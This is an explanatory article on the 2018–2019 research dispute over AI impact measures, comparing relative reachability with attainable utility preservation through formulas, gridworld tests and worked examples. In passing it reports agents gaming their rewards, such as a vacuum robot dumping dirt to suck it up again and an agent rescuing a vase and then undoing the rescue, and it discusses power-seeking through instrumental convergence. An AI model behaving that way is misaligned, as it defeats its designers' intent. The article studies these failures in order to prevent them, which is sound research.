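# Relative reachability and the 2018–2019 dispute over impact-measure baselines

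## What is an impact measure, and why does it need something to compare against?

An impact measure is a rule that scores how much an AI agent has changed its surroundings. Researchers subtract the score from the agent's reward, in the hope that the agent will do its task and leave the rest of the world roughly as it was. In 2018 and 2019, Victoria Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and a group around Alexander Turner at Oregon State University tried to define such a measure mathematically. The two groups shared this purpose but disagreed over the details, and much of their disagreement was about what the unchanged world, which the agent's effects are compared against, should look like.

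### Why an incomplete reward leads to side effects

The problem arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A designer writes the reward function, which usually covers the task and leaves out nearly everything else the designer cares about. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example, in which a robot has to move a box across a room and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because doing so saves a little time and the reward is the same whether or not the vase breaks.

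The designer can add a negative reward for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such accident in advance. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, made the same point about much more powerful systems. Such a system could satisfy the goal "filter spam" by shutting down the internet, or "cure this person's cancer" by killing the patient. After adding the safety clause "don't kill anyone", the designer would have to add another, such as "don't imprison people", and the list grows with the power of the system.

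An impact measure replaces the list with one general penalty on change. Amodei and colleagues gave two reasons why this might work. First, very different tasks can have similar side effects. For example, knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is painting or cleaning. Second, people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so it is plausible, though not certain, that an arbitrary disruption is more likely to hurt than to help.

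However, penalizing all change would go too far. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defined a side effect as a disruption of the environment that is unnecessary for the agent's objective. A robot causes a side effect if it breaks a vase it could have walked around, but not if it breaks eggs to make an omelette. A good impact measure should therefore deter the robot from breaking the vase but still let it break the eggs, without anyone having to specify which disruptions are side effects.

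### The vocabulary

Both groups modelled the agent's world as a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of acting step by step under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states (each a full description of the world at one moment), a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

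A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards by multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ to the power *t*. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps from now counts as 7.29.

The value function V(s) is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from state s if it acts as well as possible from there on. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the same total for an agent that first takes action a and then acts as well as possible. An agent that knows its Q-function simply takes the action with the highest value. Q-learning is a method for estimating the function from experience. After each step the agent shifts its old estimate towards what it has just seen:

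Q(sₜ, aₜ) ← Q(sₜ, aₜ) + α [ r + γ max Q(sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here r is the reward just received, the maximum is over the actions a available in the next state, and the learning rate α controls how big the shift is.

The last term is the no-op, the action of doing nothing for one time step. Researchers use it to calculate what would have happened without the agent. In a toy world, the designer just adds it to the list of actions. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna acknowledged that "doing nothing" has no clear meaning in the real world.

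### Gridworlds and the hidden score

Both groups tested their ideas in gridworlds, small boards of cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time. Leike, Martic, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) published a set of them for safety research in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Each board is at most ten cells by ten. On boards with a goal cell, reaching it earns 50 points and ends the episode, each step subtracts 1 point, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

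The agent learns from a visible reward on each board, but the researchers judge it by a hidden score, the performance function, which reflects what they wanted, including safety. On the board for side effects, a box blocks the way to the goal, and the agent can push it but not pull it. To take the shortest route, the agent has to push the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. If the agent pushes the box sideways instead, the route is longer but the agent can still move the box back. The performance function deducts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a continuous wall.

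*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which still uses this board, lists the totals. The short route earns 45 visible points and 35 hidden ones, while the detour earns 43 of each. An ordinary agent sees only the visible points, so it pushes the box into the corner to gain two more. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on their boards. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden score wherever the two differed. The researchers had expected this because neither algorithm had any way to guess the unstated wish.

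Such tests are useful mainly for finding failures. Leike and colleagues called them minimal safety checks, because a method that misbehaves on a board this simple is unlikely to behave well where it could do real harm. Passing is much weaker evidence that a method is safe, because each hidden score applies to only one board.

The choice of hidden score also affects whether a penalty so strong that it freezes the agent looks disastrous or merely unhelpful. On the box board, an agent that idles for 100 steps scores −100, far below the 35 of the agent that ruined the box. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) instead gave 1 point for completing the task, with a hidden deduction of 2 for doing harm. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 0, which is better than the −1 for completing the task harmfully.

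### The penalty and its two open choices

The common template for an impact penalty is short. At each step the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ ; s′ₜ)

where r is the ordinary task reward, sₜ is the current state and s′ₜ is the baseline, the state that serves as the point of comparison. The deviation measure d is the rule that says how far the current state is from the baseline. The number β converts that distance into points of reward, so it sets the price of change.

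On the box board, let D(short), D(detour) and D(idle) be the total deviation over an episode when the agent takes the short route, takes the detour or stands still. Ignoring discounting, the agent prefers the detour to the short route when β × [D(short) − D(detour)] is more than 2, the difference in visible reward. It prefers the detour to standing still when β × [D(detour) − D(idle)] is less than 143, the difference between 43 and −100. The agent ruins the box if β is too small and stands still if β is too large. If the deviation measure gives both routes the same total, no value of β will make the agent prefer the detour to the short route.

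Armstrong and Levinstein had already proposed a formula of this form, U = u − μR, with μ in place of β. They added that the task reward u should have an upper limit but the penalty R should not, so that no success at the task could outweigh an enormous impact.

The penalty needs a baseline because the world changes whether or not the agent acts. People walk about, food gets eaten, and things wear out. Amodei and colleagues considered the simplest option, penalizing the distance between the present state and the initial one, but saw that such an agent would resist every change from any source, including other people's actions. They then considered comparing the future under the agent's policy with the future under a very passive policy. This excludes changes that would have happened anyway, but it is unclear what counts as passive. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may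 do more damage than one that keeps going.

The deviation measure, d, is also hard to define. Armstrong and Levinstein pointed out that everything an AI does or fails to do changes the arrangement of particles, and that these changes compound over time. No agent can have zero impact in this physical sense, so d has to pick out the changes that matter. Even a simple distance depends on how the scene is described. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a spinning fan, which is constant under one description and constantly changing under another.

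Krakovna and colleagues made this split between baseline and deviation measure explicit, and Turner and colleagues adopted it. With the split, researchers can combine any baseline with any deviation measure and find out which of the two causes a given misbehaviour. The dispute involved three baselines: the agent's starting state, the state that would now exist if the agent had done nothing since the start, and the state that would exist if it had done nothing instead of its latest action.

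### Two earlier families of methods

Before 2018, researchers had mostly filled in the template in one of two ways, although only some of them had side effects in mind.

The first approach was to make sure the agent could return to where it started. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) wanted robots to explore without wrecking themselves. They allowed a policy only if the agent, stopped at a random moment, could still get back to its home state with at least a chosen probability. Deciding whether any such policy exists is NP-hard in general, meaning no fast method is known for all cases, so they enforced a stricter condition that a computer can handle efficiently.

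In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together, one to do the task and one to undo it. Before each step of the task, the algorithm checks the undoing policy's Q-value for the proposed action, which in the simplest case is the probability that the reset will succeed. If the value is below a threshold, the algorithm blocks the action and the undoing policy takes over. In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78 per cent, and the agent needed no more steps to solve the task.

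This worked well for its purpose, which was to spare experimenters the work of resetting robots. Krakovna described two defects in the approach as a general remedy for side effects. In terms of the template, the baseline is the starting state and the deviation measure depends only on whether the agent can still reach it. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent any irreversible event, including a person eating a meal. And once the task requires something irreversible, further damage doesn't increase the penalty. The omelette robot can never return to the starting state after breaking its eggs, so breaking the vase too adds no penalty. The box board shows the same defect. Whichever way the box is pushed, the agent ends up on the far side and cannot restore both itself and the box to their starting positions. Both routes get the maximum penalty, so no value of β helps.

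Armstrong and Levinstein represent the second family, the low-impact proposals. Their paper appeared in 2017, though its title page carries the date 2015, and Krakovna credited it in the AXRP interview with introducing the comparison with inaction. Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. To make that world a real possibility, they imagined the start signal passing through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. They then described each possible world by millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One of their penalties is

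R = max | P(V | on) − P(V | off) |

where V is a complete list of values for all those facts, and the maximum picks the list whose probability depends most on whether the AI is running. Nobody has to measure the facts, because the AI works from its own best estimate of R. The hope is that an AI cannot gain great power without disturbing at least some of them. Another version in the same paper replaces the facts with a large set of utility functions and asks how much the AI's existence changes the expected value of each, which is not far from what Turner later proposed.

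Armstrong and Levinstein reasoned about these measures without building an agent. Krakovna objected that a distance of this kind is symmetric, so it penalizes saving a vase that would have broken as much as breaking a vase that would have survived. An agent tasked with rescuing a vase could collect its reward and then smash the vase to return the world to the state it would otherwise have been in.

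Leike and colleagues had described most of this dilemma in November 2017. They warned that the inaction baseline fails when inaction leads to an undesirable result, suggested comparing against a past state such as the starting state instead, and left the question to further research.

### The exchange from June 2018 to early 2019

Krakovna took reachability from the first family and comparison with inaction from the second. Her post of 6 June 2018 presented the first paper on relative reachability, which penalises the agent for making states harder to reach than they would be from the baseline.

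In September 2018 Turner replied with his own proposal in the online post *Towards a New Impact Measure*, writing that "Impact isn't quite about state reachability." His method, AUP, penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. The first AUP paper, written with Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Prasad Tadepalli of Oregon State, followed in February 2019. It introduced the third baseline, which compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing, and reported that AUP matched or beat relative reachability on five gridworlds.

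In early 2019, Krakovna and colleagues revised their paper. They proposed a new variant of Turner's baseline and compared a version of his deviation measure with their own, so each group had now tried the other's idea in its own test environments.

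## How does relative reachability measure side effects?

Relative reachability began as a fix for a simpler measure, which penalises an agent according to how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) call this simpler measure unreachability in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. (The paper came out in June 2018 under a different title and was renamed in an early 2019 revision.) Both measures start from a number for how easily the agent can get from one state to another.

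### Reachability as a number

Let N be the number of steps the agent takes to get from state x to state y. N may depend on chance, and it is infinite if the agent never arrives. The reachability of y from x is

R(x; y) = max E[ γ^N ]

where the maximum is over all policies, E stands for the average over chance, and γ is a discount factor. The designer can set this γ separately from the one for rewards. With γ = 0.99, a state five steps away has a reachability of 0.951 and a state a hundred steps away has 0.366. A state the agent can never reach has 0. If the only route takes five steps but works just half the time, and otherwise leaves the agent stuck, the reachability is 0.475.

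This is the value function of an agent whose only reward is one point for arriving at y. A computer can therefore find it as it would any other value function, by working backwards from the target:

R(y; y) = 1

R(x; y) = γ · maxₐ Σ p(z | x, a) · R(z; y), for x ≠ y

Here p(z | x, a) is the probability that action a takes the agent from x to z, and the sum runs over all states z. The reachability of y from x is the expected reachability of y after the best action, multiplied by γ to discount for the step taken.

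Setting γ to 1 gives undiscounted reachability, which is the agent's highest achievable probability of ever reaching y. In a deterministic world, this is 1 if the agent can reach y and 0 if it can't. Krakovna and colleagues prove that discounted reachability approaches undiscounted reachability as γ approaches 1.

The choice between undiscounted and discounted reachability determines whether the agent is penalized for damage it could repair. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna discussed a broken vase that the agent could fix and put back on the table. With an undiscounted measure, there is no penalty for the breakage because the intact vase is still reachable, while a discounted measure adds a penalty for the delay. If the repair takes ten steps, the discounted reachability of the intact vase falls from 1 to 0.904. If the vase is beyond repair, it falls to 0.

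### One vase or a hundred

The unreachability measure is

d_UR(sₜ ; s′ₜ) = 1 − R(sₜ ; s′ₜ)

so it is 0 when the agent is already in the baseline state and 1 when it can't get there at all. There is a respectable argument for it, at least when the baseline is the starting state. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, prove that an agent which keeps its initial state reachable can lose only a limited amount of value for the goal its designers really had in mind. They add that this is often impossible, because the world contains irreversible changes.

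As in the omelette robot example, such a penalty stops discouraging further damage once something irreversible has happened. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking one raises the penalty to its maximum of 1, so breaking the other ninety-nine adds nothing. Krakovna called this a "what the hell effect", and the paper's term for it is magnitude insensitivity.

A hard constraint of the kind Moldovan and Abbeel used would not help the omelette robot either, because it would forbid breaking the eggs no matter how much the omelette was worth.

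The box board has the same problem on a smaller scale, since both routes have an unreachability of 1. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna granted that one could dismiss this as an artefact of a toy board, but she thought it pointed to something important: irreversibility comes in degrees. A box against a wall can still be moved in some directions, unlike a box in a corner.

### Counting what the agent has cut off

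Relative reachability replaces the question "can the agent get back to the baseline?" with the same question about every state there is. For each state s, it compares how easily the agent could reach s from the baseline with how easily it can reach s from where it is now. It records the loss, if there is one, and averages the losses:

d_RR(sₜ ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σ max( R(s′ₜ ; s) − R(sₜ ; s), 0 )

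|S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over all of them. The "max( … , 0)" discards gains, so a state that has become easier to reach counts as zero and cannot cancel a loss elsewhere. (Whether a penalty ought to ignore gains is a separate argument, which the two groups had later.) The result lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 whenever the agent can reach every state at least as easily as it could from the baseline.

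On the box board, once the box is in the corner, the agent can no longer reach any state where the box is somewhere else. Pushing the box to the right makes far fewer states unreachable. The average loss of reachability is larger for the corner, so a suitable β now makes the detour worth its two extra steps.

The June 2018 version used "coverage" to mean how easily the agent can reach states, and it added up the losses without dividing by |S|. On any one board, choosing a smaller β has the same effect as dividing by |S|. But the sum grows with the number of states, so a β that suits a small room would be much too strict in a large one.

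### Two vases, worked through

The paper's appendix has an example small enough to do by hand. A room contains two vases, the agent can break either one, and its task is to do nothing. There are four states. The table gives the reachability of each state from three positions, and setting γ = 1 gives the undiscounted values.

| Target state | From "both intact" | From "only vase 1 broken" | From "both broken" |
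|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only vase 1 broken | γ | 1 | 0 |
| Only vase 2 broken | γ | 0 | 0 |
| Both broken | γ² | γ | 1 |

The baseline is "both intact", since that is what doing nothing leads to. Without discounting, the agent can reach all four states from the baseline. After breaking vase 1, it can no longer reach "both intact" or "only vase 2 broken", so the penalty is 2/4, or 1/2. After breaking both vases, it can reach only the state it is in, so it has lost three of the four states and the penalty is 3/4. Unreachability gives a penalty of 1 in both cases, because the agent cannot get back to two intact vases.

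With discounting, breaking vase 1 causes a reachability loss of 1 for "both intact" and γ for "only vase 2 broken". The other two states become easier to reach, so their losses count as zero. The penalty is (1 + γ)/4, which is 0.4975 at γ = 0.99. If both vases are broken, the loss is 1 for "both intact" and γ for each state with one broken vase, so the penalty is (1 + 2γ)/4, or 0.745. As γ approaches 1, the two penalties approach their undiscounted values of 1/2 and 3/4.

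The same four states also cover the omelette example if eggs replace vase 1. Suppose the omelette is worth 50 points, walking through the remaining vase saves 2 points, and the agent receives the undiscounted penalty once, at the end. Breaking the eggs adds a penalty of β/2, so the agent makes the omelette if β is below 100. Breaking the vase as well adds another β/4, so the agent goes around it if β is above 8. Any β between 8 and 100 gives the right behaviour. Under unreachability, breaking the vase as well adds no further penalty, so no β gives the right behaviour.

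Relative reachability only partly fixes the "what the hell effect", though. In a room with many separate breakable things, each breakage halves the number of states the agent can still reach, so the penalty for breaking k of them is 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The first breakage adds 0.5, the second 0.25, the third 0.125, and the tenth less than 0.001. The penalty for smashing all hundred is less than twice the penalty for smashing one. If a task worth 50 points required ten separate irreversible steps, the agent would refuse to do it if β were higher than about 50. At that β, an unnecessary eleventh breakage would lower the agent's score by only about 0.02 points, so the agent would accept the breakage for a shortcut worth 2 points. Relative reachability always penalizes more damage more heavily, but in a case like this the added penalty is too small to deter further damage.

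### The four requirements and the first experiments

The June 2018 paper set out four properties that a measure of side effects should have. Rohin Shah, then at the University of California, Berkeley, restated them that month in his Alignment Newsletter:

- The agent should pay for side effects, and not for effects its objective requires.
- It should pay for what it causes itself, and not for what happens in the environment anyway.
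- Irreversible effects should cost more than reversible ones.
- Several irreversible effects should cost more than one.

The deviation measure accounts for the last two items on this list, and the inaction baseline is meant to secure the second. The first depends on β. Relative reachability penalises breaking the eggs, and, as Shah noted, the agent breaks them only if the penalty is small enough for the reward to outweigh it.

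Shah thought the solution worked well in theory compared with other proposals, but he worried about what happens when the properties interact. His example was an agent that cuts down trees to build a house. A shallow pond then dries up because it has lost their shade, and the wind brings down more leaves because the trees no longer block it. None of this happens in the world where the agent did nothing, so the agent is penalized for all of it, even though it is only a consequence of something the task required. The longer an agent acts, the more its world differs from the baseline and the less useful the comparison becomes.

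Krakovna and colleagues tested the measure on three boards, using a tabular Q-learning agent, which stores a separate Q-value for each state and action, with each of five penalties. On Box, the board with the corner, the agent with relative reachability took the detour and got a hidden score of 43, while the agent with the penalty for losing the starting state took the short route and got 35. The other two boards have a conveyor belt. In Vase, the belt carries a vase that the agent earns a reward for rescuing, and in Sushi, it carries a dish to a diner, which the agent should leave alone. Krakovna reported in her June post that an agent with a low-impact penalty rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt, while the agent with the starting-state penalty took the diner's sushi. Of the five penalties, only relative reachability with the inaction baseline passed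 on all three boards.

That is a fair result for a proof of concept, but it is limited evidence that the measure prevents side effects, because only one of the three boards, Box, had any damage to prevent. Krakovna designed the conveyor belt to catch bad incentives that a penalty might introduce, and an agent with no penalty would behave correctly there.

The 2019 revision also narrowed the claim. With the inaction baseline, relative reachability passed on Vase only in its undiscounted, decrease-only form. With the discounted form, the agent put the vase back on the belt. The starting-state penalty no longer led the agent to steal the sushi, because on that board the agent can't reach the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is constant. This doesn't affect the June ranking, since the same penalty fails on Box.

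By early 2019 the list of requirements had also changed. The slides for Krakovna's talk, *Measuring side effects* (2019), list four: generality across tasks and environments, granularity, no incentive to interfere and no incentive to offset. A fifth bullet contains only dots and a question mark. Granularity means a higher penalty for more disruptions, and Box was now the test for it. The list no longer included a higher penalty for irreversible effects than for reversible ones, and it now had a separate entry for offsetting, the behaviour of the agent that puts the vase back.

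### A test by other researchers

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues at Berkeley compared relative reachability with their own algorithm in gridworlds they designed. People have already arranged a room to suit themselves before a robot enters it, so the algorithm infers what they wanted from the state of the room. The comparison used undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline, and also included a cruder penalty on any change in a list of features.

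Relative reachability worked as intended in the tests for damage. It steered the robot around a vase in the direct path, since breaking the vase would put every state with an intact vase out of reach. It also kept the robot from stepping on and breaking a toy train that ran around a track. Under the cruder penalty, the robot broke the train at once to stop the train's position from changing. In another room, the vase stood where the previous occupant would never have walked, so its being intact was no evidence that anybody cared about it. The robot running the Berkeley group's own algorithm broke that vase, but the robot with relative reachability did not.

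Relative reachability failed where people wanted an irreversible change. In one task, people want a toy train to keep running, but it stops after ten steps without a fresh battery. Nobody replaces the batteries, so using one is irreversible. When the reward included keeping the train running, relative reachability completed the task only with a small β. When the reward covered only the robot's destination, the robot let the train run down. Relative reachability also failed to pick apples on a board where the reward was zero and the robot had to infer that somebody wanted them.

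The apple task is hardly a fair test, because no impact penalty gives an agent a reason to do anything. The battery task is more informative. Shah and colleagues conclude that relative reachability and Turner's method both penalise every irreversible effect, "including ones that humans *want*". The formula cannot prevent this, because R depends on what the agent can reach, not on what people want.

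### Why not use empowerment?

Researchers already had a measure of how many futures are open to an agent, called empowerment, and Krakovna and colleagues had to explain why they didn't simply use it. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, give the original definition:

E(s) = max I(A ; S_H | s)

A is a sequence of H actions that starts in state s, and S_H is the state the agent ends up in. I is their mutual information, the number of bits an observer learns about the outcome from knowing the actions. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing the sequence at random. In a deterministic world with separate states, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach.

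In the two-vase room, if the agent has time for two actions and may also wait, "both intact" has an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Empowerment is 1 bit with one vase broken and 0 with both broken. Each broken vase lowers empowerment by exactly one bit, so the hundredth in a large room would lower it as much as the first. Empowerment therefore does better than relative reachability on sensitivity to magnitude, because the logarithm turns each halving of the number of reachable states into the same one-bit loss.

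Krakovna and colleagues also rejected empowerment because it has no baseline to compare with. An agent that tries to keep its empowerment high therefore has a reason to stop anybody who is about to use something up. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna gave the example of a person eating a sandwich, which removes every option that involves the sandwich.

Penalising only the drop in empowerment relative to a baseline fails when the agent swaps one option for another. Suppose vase 2 would have broken if the agent had done nothing, but the agent acts and vase 1 breaks instead. The agent can reach two states either way, so its empowerment stays at one bit and the penalty is zero. Relative reachability compares the states one by one, and gives a penalty of 1/4 because "only vase 2 broken" was reachable from the baseline and no longer is. The paper's own example is an agent that replaces the sushi on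 the conveyor belt with a vase. Its empowerment might not change, in which case it would receive no penalty for destroying the vase.

### What the definition demands

In the revised experiments, which used small boards, the agent kept a table of R(x; y) for all pairs of states. The values started at 1 where x and y were the same and 0 everywhere else. Each time the agent moved from one state to another, it checked whether the new link gave a shorter route between any pair, and updated the table. This method assumes a deterministic world. It also means that the agent is not penalized at first for cutting off states it has never discovered, because the table lists them as unreachable from the baseline too.

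The table makes the method impractical on anything much larger. Turner and colleagues point out that the work needed to naively estimate every reachability function grows with the square of the number of states. Fifty states make 2,500 pairs, and a billion make 10¹⁸. SafeLife, the video game in which Turner's group tested their own method in 2020, has billions of states. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that the exact measure was not tractable beyond gridworlds and suggested, as future work, learning to reach a set of representative states instead. They also used a perfect simulator to find out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and a robot in a real kitchen doesn't have one.

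For large worlds the appendix offers a variant that gives credit for getting close. It needs a distance δ between states, and replaces R with

R_δ(x; s) = max Σₜ (1 − γ) · γᵗ · E[ exp(−δ(xₜ, s)) ]

where xₜ is the state the agent is in t steps after leaving x. Each step spent exactly at s earns a credit of 1 before discounting, each step at a distance of 0.1 earns 0.90, and each step at a distance of 3 earns 0.05. If δ is infinite between any two different states, the formula gives back ordinary reachability, provided the agent can stay at s once it has arrived. The variant spares the agent from having to restore a room down to the last speck of dust. But somebody has to choose δ, and a distance between states depends on how the designer describes them, which was already a weakness of the low-impact proposals.

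The plain definition also has that weakness, because it gives every state the same weight. If a vase can only be intact or broken, breaking it rules out half of all states. If the designer also records which of nine places the intact vase is standing in, and the agent can move it freely among them, breaking it rules out nine tenths. The penalty nearly doubles, although the vase is no more valuable. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that people care much more about some states than others, and proposed a separate weight for each state, which the agent might learn from human feedback. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna said that an impact measure that ignores human preferences altogether probably can't be useful. Ji and colleagues have since found a related problem with empowerment. When some rewards are more likely than others, a state with high empowerment can leave an agent poorly placed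 to adapt to a new reward.

Discounted reachability also counts only the time needed to reach a state. If the agent could restore the baseline in one step, but only by losing a huge amount of reward, the measure would still treat the baseline as easy to reach. The authors suggested adding a term for such losses.

Relative reachability does not measure some effects that leave the agent with as many future options as before. Krakovna wrote in June 2018 that people might still care about such changes. She thought it might be possible to extend the measure to account for them, but expected that this could bring back the problem of an agent that rescues a vase and then breaks it.

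## How does attainable utility preservation differ from relative reachability?

Relative reachability measures which states an agent can still reach, while attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures how well it could pursue other goals. Turner developed AUP in his September 2018 post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, and he and his co-authors reduced it to a short formula in their 2019 paper. Although the two measures started from different ideas, they have nearly the same mathematical form.

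### Impact as a change in ability

Turner started with an intuitive definition of bad impact, a "decrease in our ability to achieve our goals", and broadened it to define impact as any change in that ability, for better or worse. By this definition, making one paperclip has a low impact because the agent has plenty of energy left for other things, but turning the planet into paperclips has a high impact because it uses up energy that the agent can't recover.

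The definition covers two kinds of change, and Turner wanted the penalty to apply to both. An agent that spends resources on its task no longer has them for other goals, which is an opportunity cost. An agent can also acquire things that help with almost any goal, such as energy, computing power or better planning algorithms. Researchers call this overlap in what different goals require "instrumental convergence" and worry that it could lead an AI to seek power whatever its task is.

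Measuring people's abilities directly would be complicated, so Turner used the agent's own abilities as a stand-in. In an interview with AXRP (2021), he described the original idea as an agent that doesn't know what goal people really want it to pursue, but does well in the end because it preserves its ability to do a range of things. If the designer later corrects a mistake in the reward function, the agent should still be able to do the job properly.

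The 2018 version was far too large to compute because it included every goal that a computer program could express as a score between 0 and 1, with more weight on simpler goals. Turner offered a proof that an action which changes the agent's prospects for its own goal must also change its prospects for at least one other goal. A commenter on his post found the proof unclear and gave a simpler one, which uses a goal that scores 1 if the agent performs the action and 0 if it does nothing. The action changes the agent's prospects for that goal, so the theorem holds. But the theorem guarantees very little, because a goal invented for the proof may have nothing to do with what people care about. It also may not hold for a short list of goals, which is what the 2019 paper uses.

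### The 2019 formula

In the version by Turner and colleagues, the designer picks a limited number of auxiliary reward functions, which are not part of the agent's task. The agent learns a Q-function Qᵢ for each of them while it learns the task itself. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

where ∅ is the no-op and the sum runs over the auxiliary rewards. Each term compares how well the agent could do at one goal after taking the action with how well it could do after waiting for one step. Waiting itself always has a penalty of 0.

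For example, suppose the agent in the room with two vases is considering whether to break vase 1. γ is 0.9, and there are three auxiliary rewards, each of which gives one point for every step in which some condition holds.

| Condition that pays one point per step | Q-value of waiting | Q-value of breaking vase 1 | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase 1 is intact | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Vase 2 is intact | 10 | 10 | 0 |
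| Vase 1 is broken | 8.1 | 9 | 0.9 |

The penalty is 9.9. Nearly all of it comes from losing vase 1, but 0.9 comes from a gain, because an agent that wanted the vase broken would achieve that one step sooner.

The formula then divides the penalty by a scale term and subtracts the result from the task reward:

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The number λ sets the size of the penalty for change, as β does for relative reachability. In the example, Scale is 28.1, so the fraction is 0.352. With λ at two thirds, the penalty for breaking the vase is about 0.23 points, so the agent breaks it only for a shortcut worth more than that.

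Dividing by Scale makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. If the designer doubles every auxiliary reward, Penalty and Scale both double and the agent behaves as before. In the 2018 post, Turner used a physical unit instead. He imagined a device that spends a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip, and gave the agent a budget of N times the impact of using it. A commenter worried that people might accept the paperclip device but become slightly more likely to switch the agent off after any other action, which would leave the agent unable to do anything useful.

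The first version of the 2019 paper replaced the device with one hundredth of Scale, the impact of shutting the agent down, and kept the budget N. Dividing by N hundredths of Scale is the same as dividing by Scale and multiplying by 100/N, so λ equals 100/N. The experiments used N = 150 by default, which gives the λ of two thirds used above.

### Why λ must stay below 1

On the boards that Turner and colleagues used, the agent receives 1 point for reaching its goal, and the episode then ends. Once it has ended, the agent can't collect any auxiliary reward, so every Qᵢ(s, a) is 0 for the action that enters the goal. The auxiliary rewards are never negative, so

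Penalty(s, a) = Σ | 0 − Qᵢ(s, ∅) | = Scale(s)

and the fraction is exactly 1. The agent therefore receives 1 − λ for finishing. If λ is greater than 1, finishing lowers its score while waiting costs nothing, so the agent never finishes. The experiments agreed: agents never ended a level when N was below 100. With λ at two thirds, finishing is worth a third of a point, and this also has to cover any penalties along the way.

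This limit follows from the rule that success ends the episode. A cleaning robot that keeps running after it has cleaned the kitchen retains most of its abilities, so its penalty for finishing need not be close to λ.

Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a very high penalty weight, λ, and lowering it slowly until the agent does something useful. This is safe only if the agent becomes steadily less cautious as λ falls, which seemed to happen in their tests.

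The scale term also changes how the penalty treats repeated damage. Suppose a room has a hundred vases, each with an auxiliary reward giving one point per step while that vase is intact. With γ at 0.9, the penalty is 0.009λ for breaking the first vase and 0.9λ for breaking the last, because by then Scale includes only that vase's reward. Under relative reachability, each breakage adds half as much to the penalty as the one before. If attainable utility preservation used one auxiliary reward per state, as in relative reachability, the penalty for each breakage would be about λ/2 (ignoring discounting), because each would rule out half of the states still within reach. The improvement therefore comes from comparing each action with the agent's current abilities, and relative reachability could use the same scaling.

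### Choosing the auxiliary rewards

In the main experiments, Turner and colleagues used 30 auxiliary rewards, each giving every state a random number between 0 and 1. They expected even random goals to be useful because many goals depend on the same resources and opportunities.

For larger worlds, they proposed goals loosely related to the agent's surroundings. A designer might train an agent to handle vases, then to clean, and then to make widgets with the factory's equipment. The designer could then give it a more ambitious task and keep the three learned Q-functions as auxiliaries. The penalty would apply to anything that affected the vases, the cleanliness of the floor or the equipment, so the designer wouldn't need to list forbidden side effects. However, someone still has to choose the training tasks, and effects irrelevant to all of them go unpenalised. One commenter on the 2018 post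 had already objected that the method depended crucially on having a good set of utilities.

The simplest choice is to use the agent's own task reward as the only auxiliary reward. The first version of the 2019 paper describes a vacuum robot that earns half a point the first time it sucks up dirt, a quarter the second, and so on. To get more reward, the robot dumps the dirt and sucks it up again. Turner and colleagues scaled the penalty by the impact of an action that makes the robot wait, and found that each suck then incurs a fixed penalty of 1/(Nγ). If that penalty is 0.1, the robot stops after three sucks at most, because the fourth would earn only 0.0625. They conceded that this doesn't always produce the behaviour the designer wants. For example, if new dirt keeps appearing, the robot can often do better by waiting.

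In a later review of his post, Turner made this version central to his argument. He now thought seeking power was the worst part of goal-directed behaviour, and asked what would happen if an agent were penalised for becoming more able to achieve its own goal.

### One formula for both measures

When Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) revised their paper in early 2019, originally called *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, they wrote both deviation measures in a common form:

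d(sₜ ; s′ₜ) = Σ wₓ · f( Vₓ(s′ₜ) − Vₓ(sₜ) )

Here x is one of the things the agent might try to achieve, Vₓ(s) is how well it could achieve x from state s, and wₓ is the weight of x. For each x, the function f turns the difference in Vₓ between the baseline state and the current state into a penalty.

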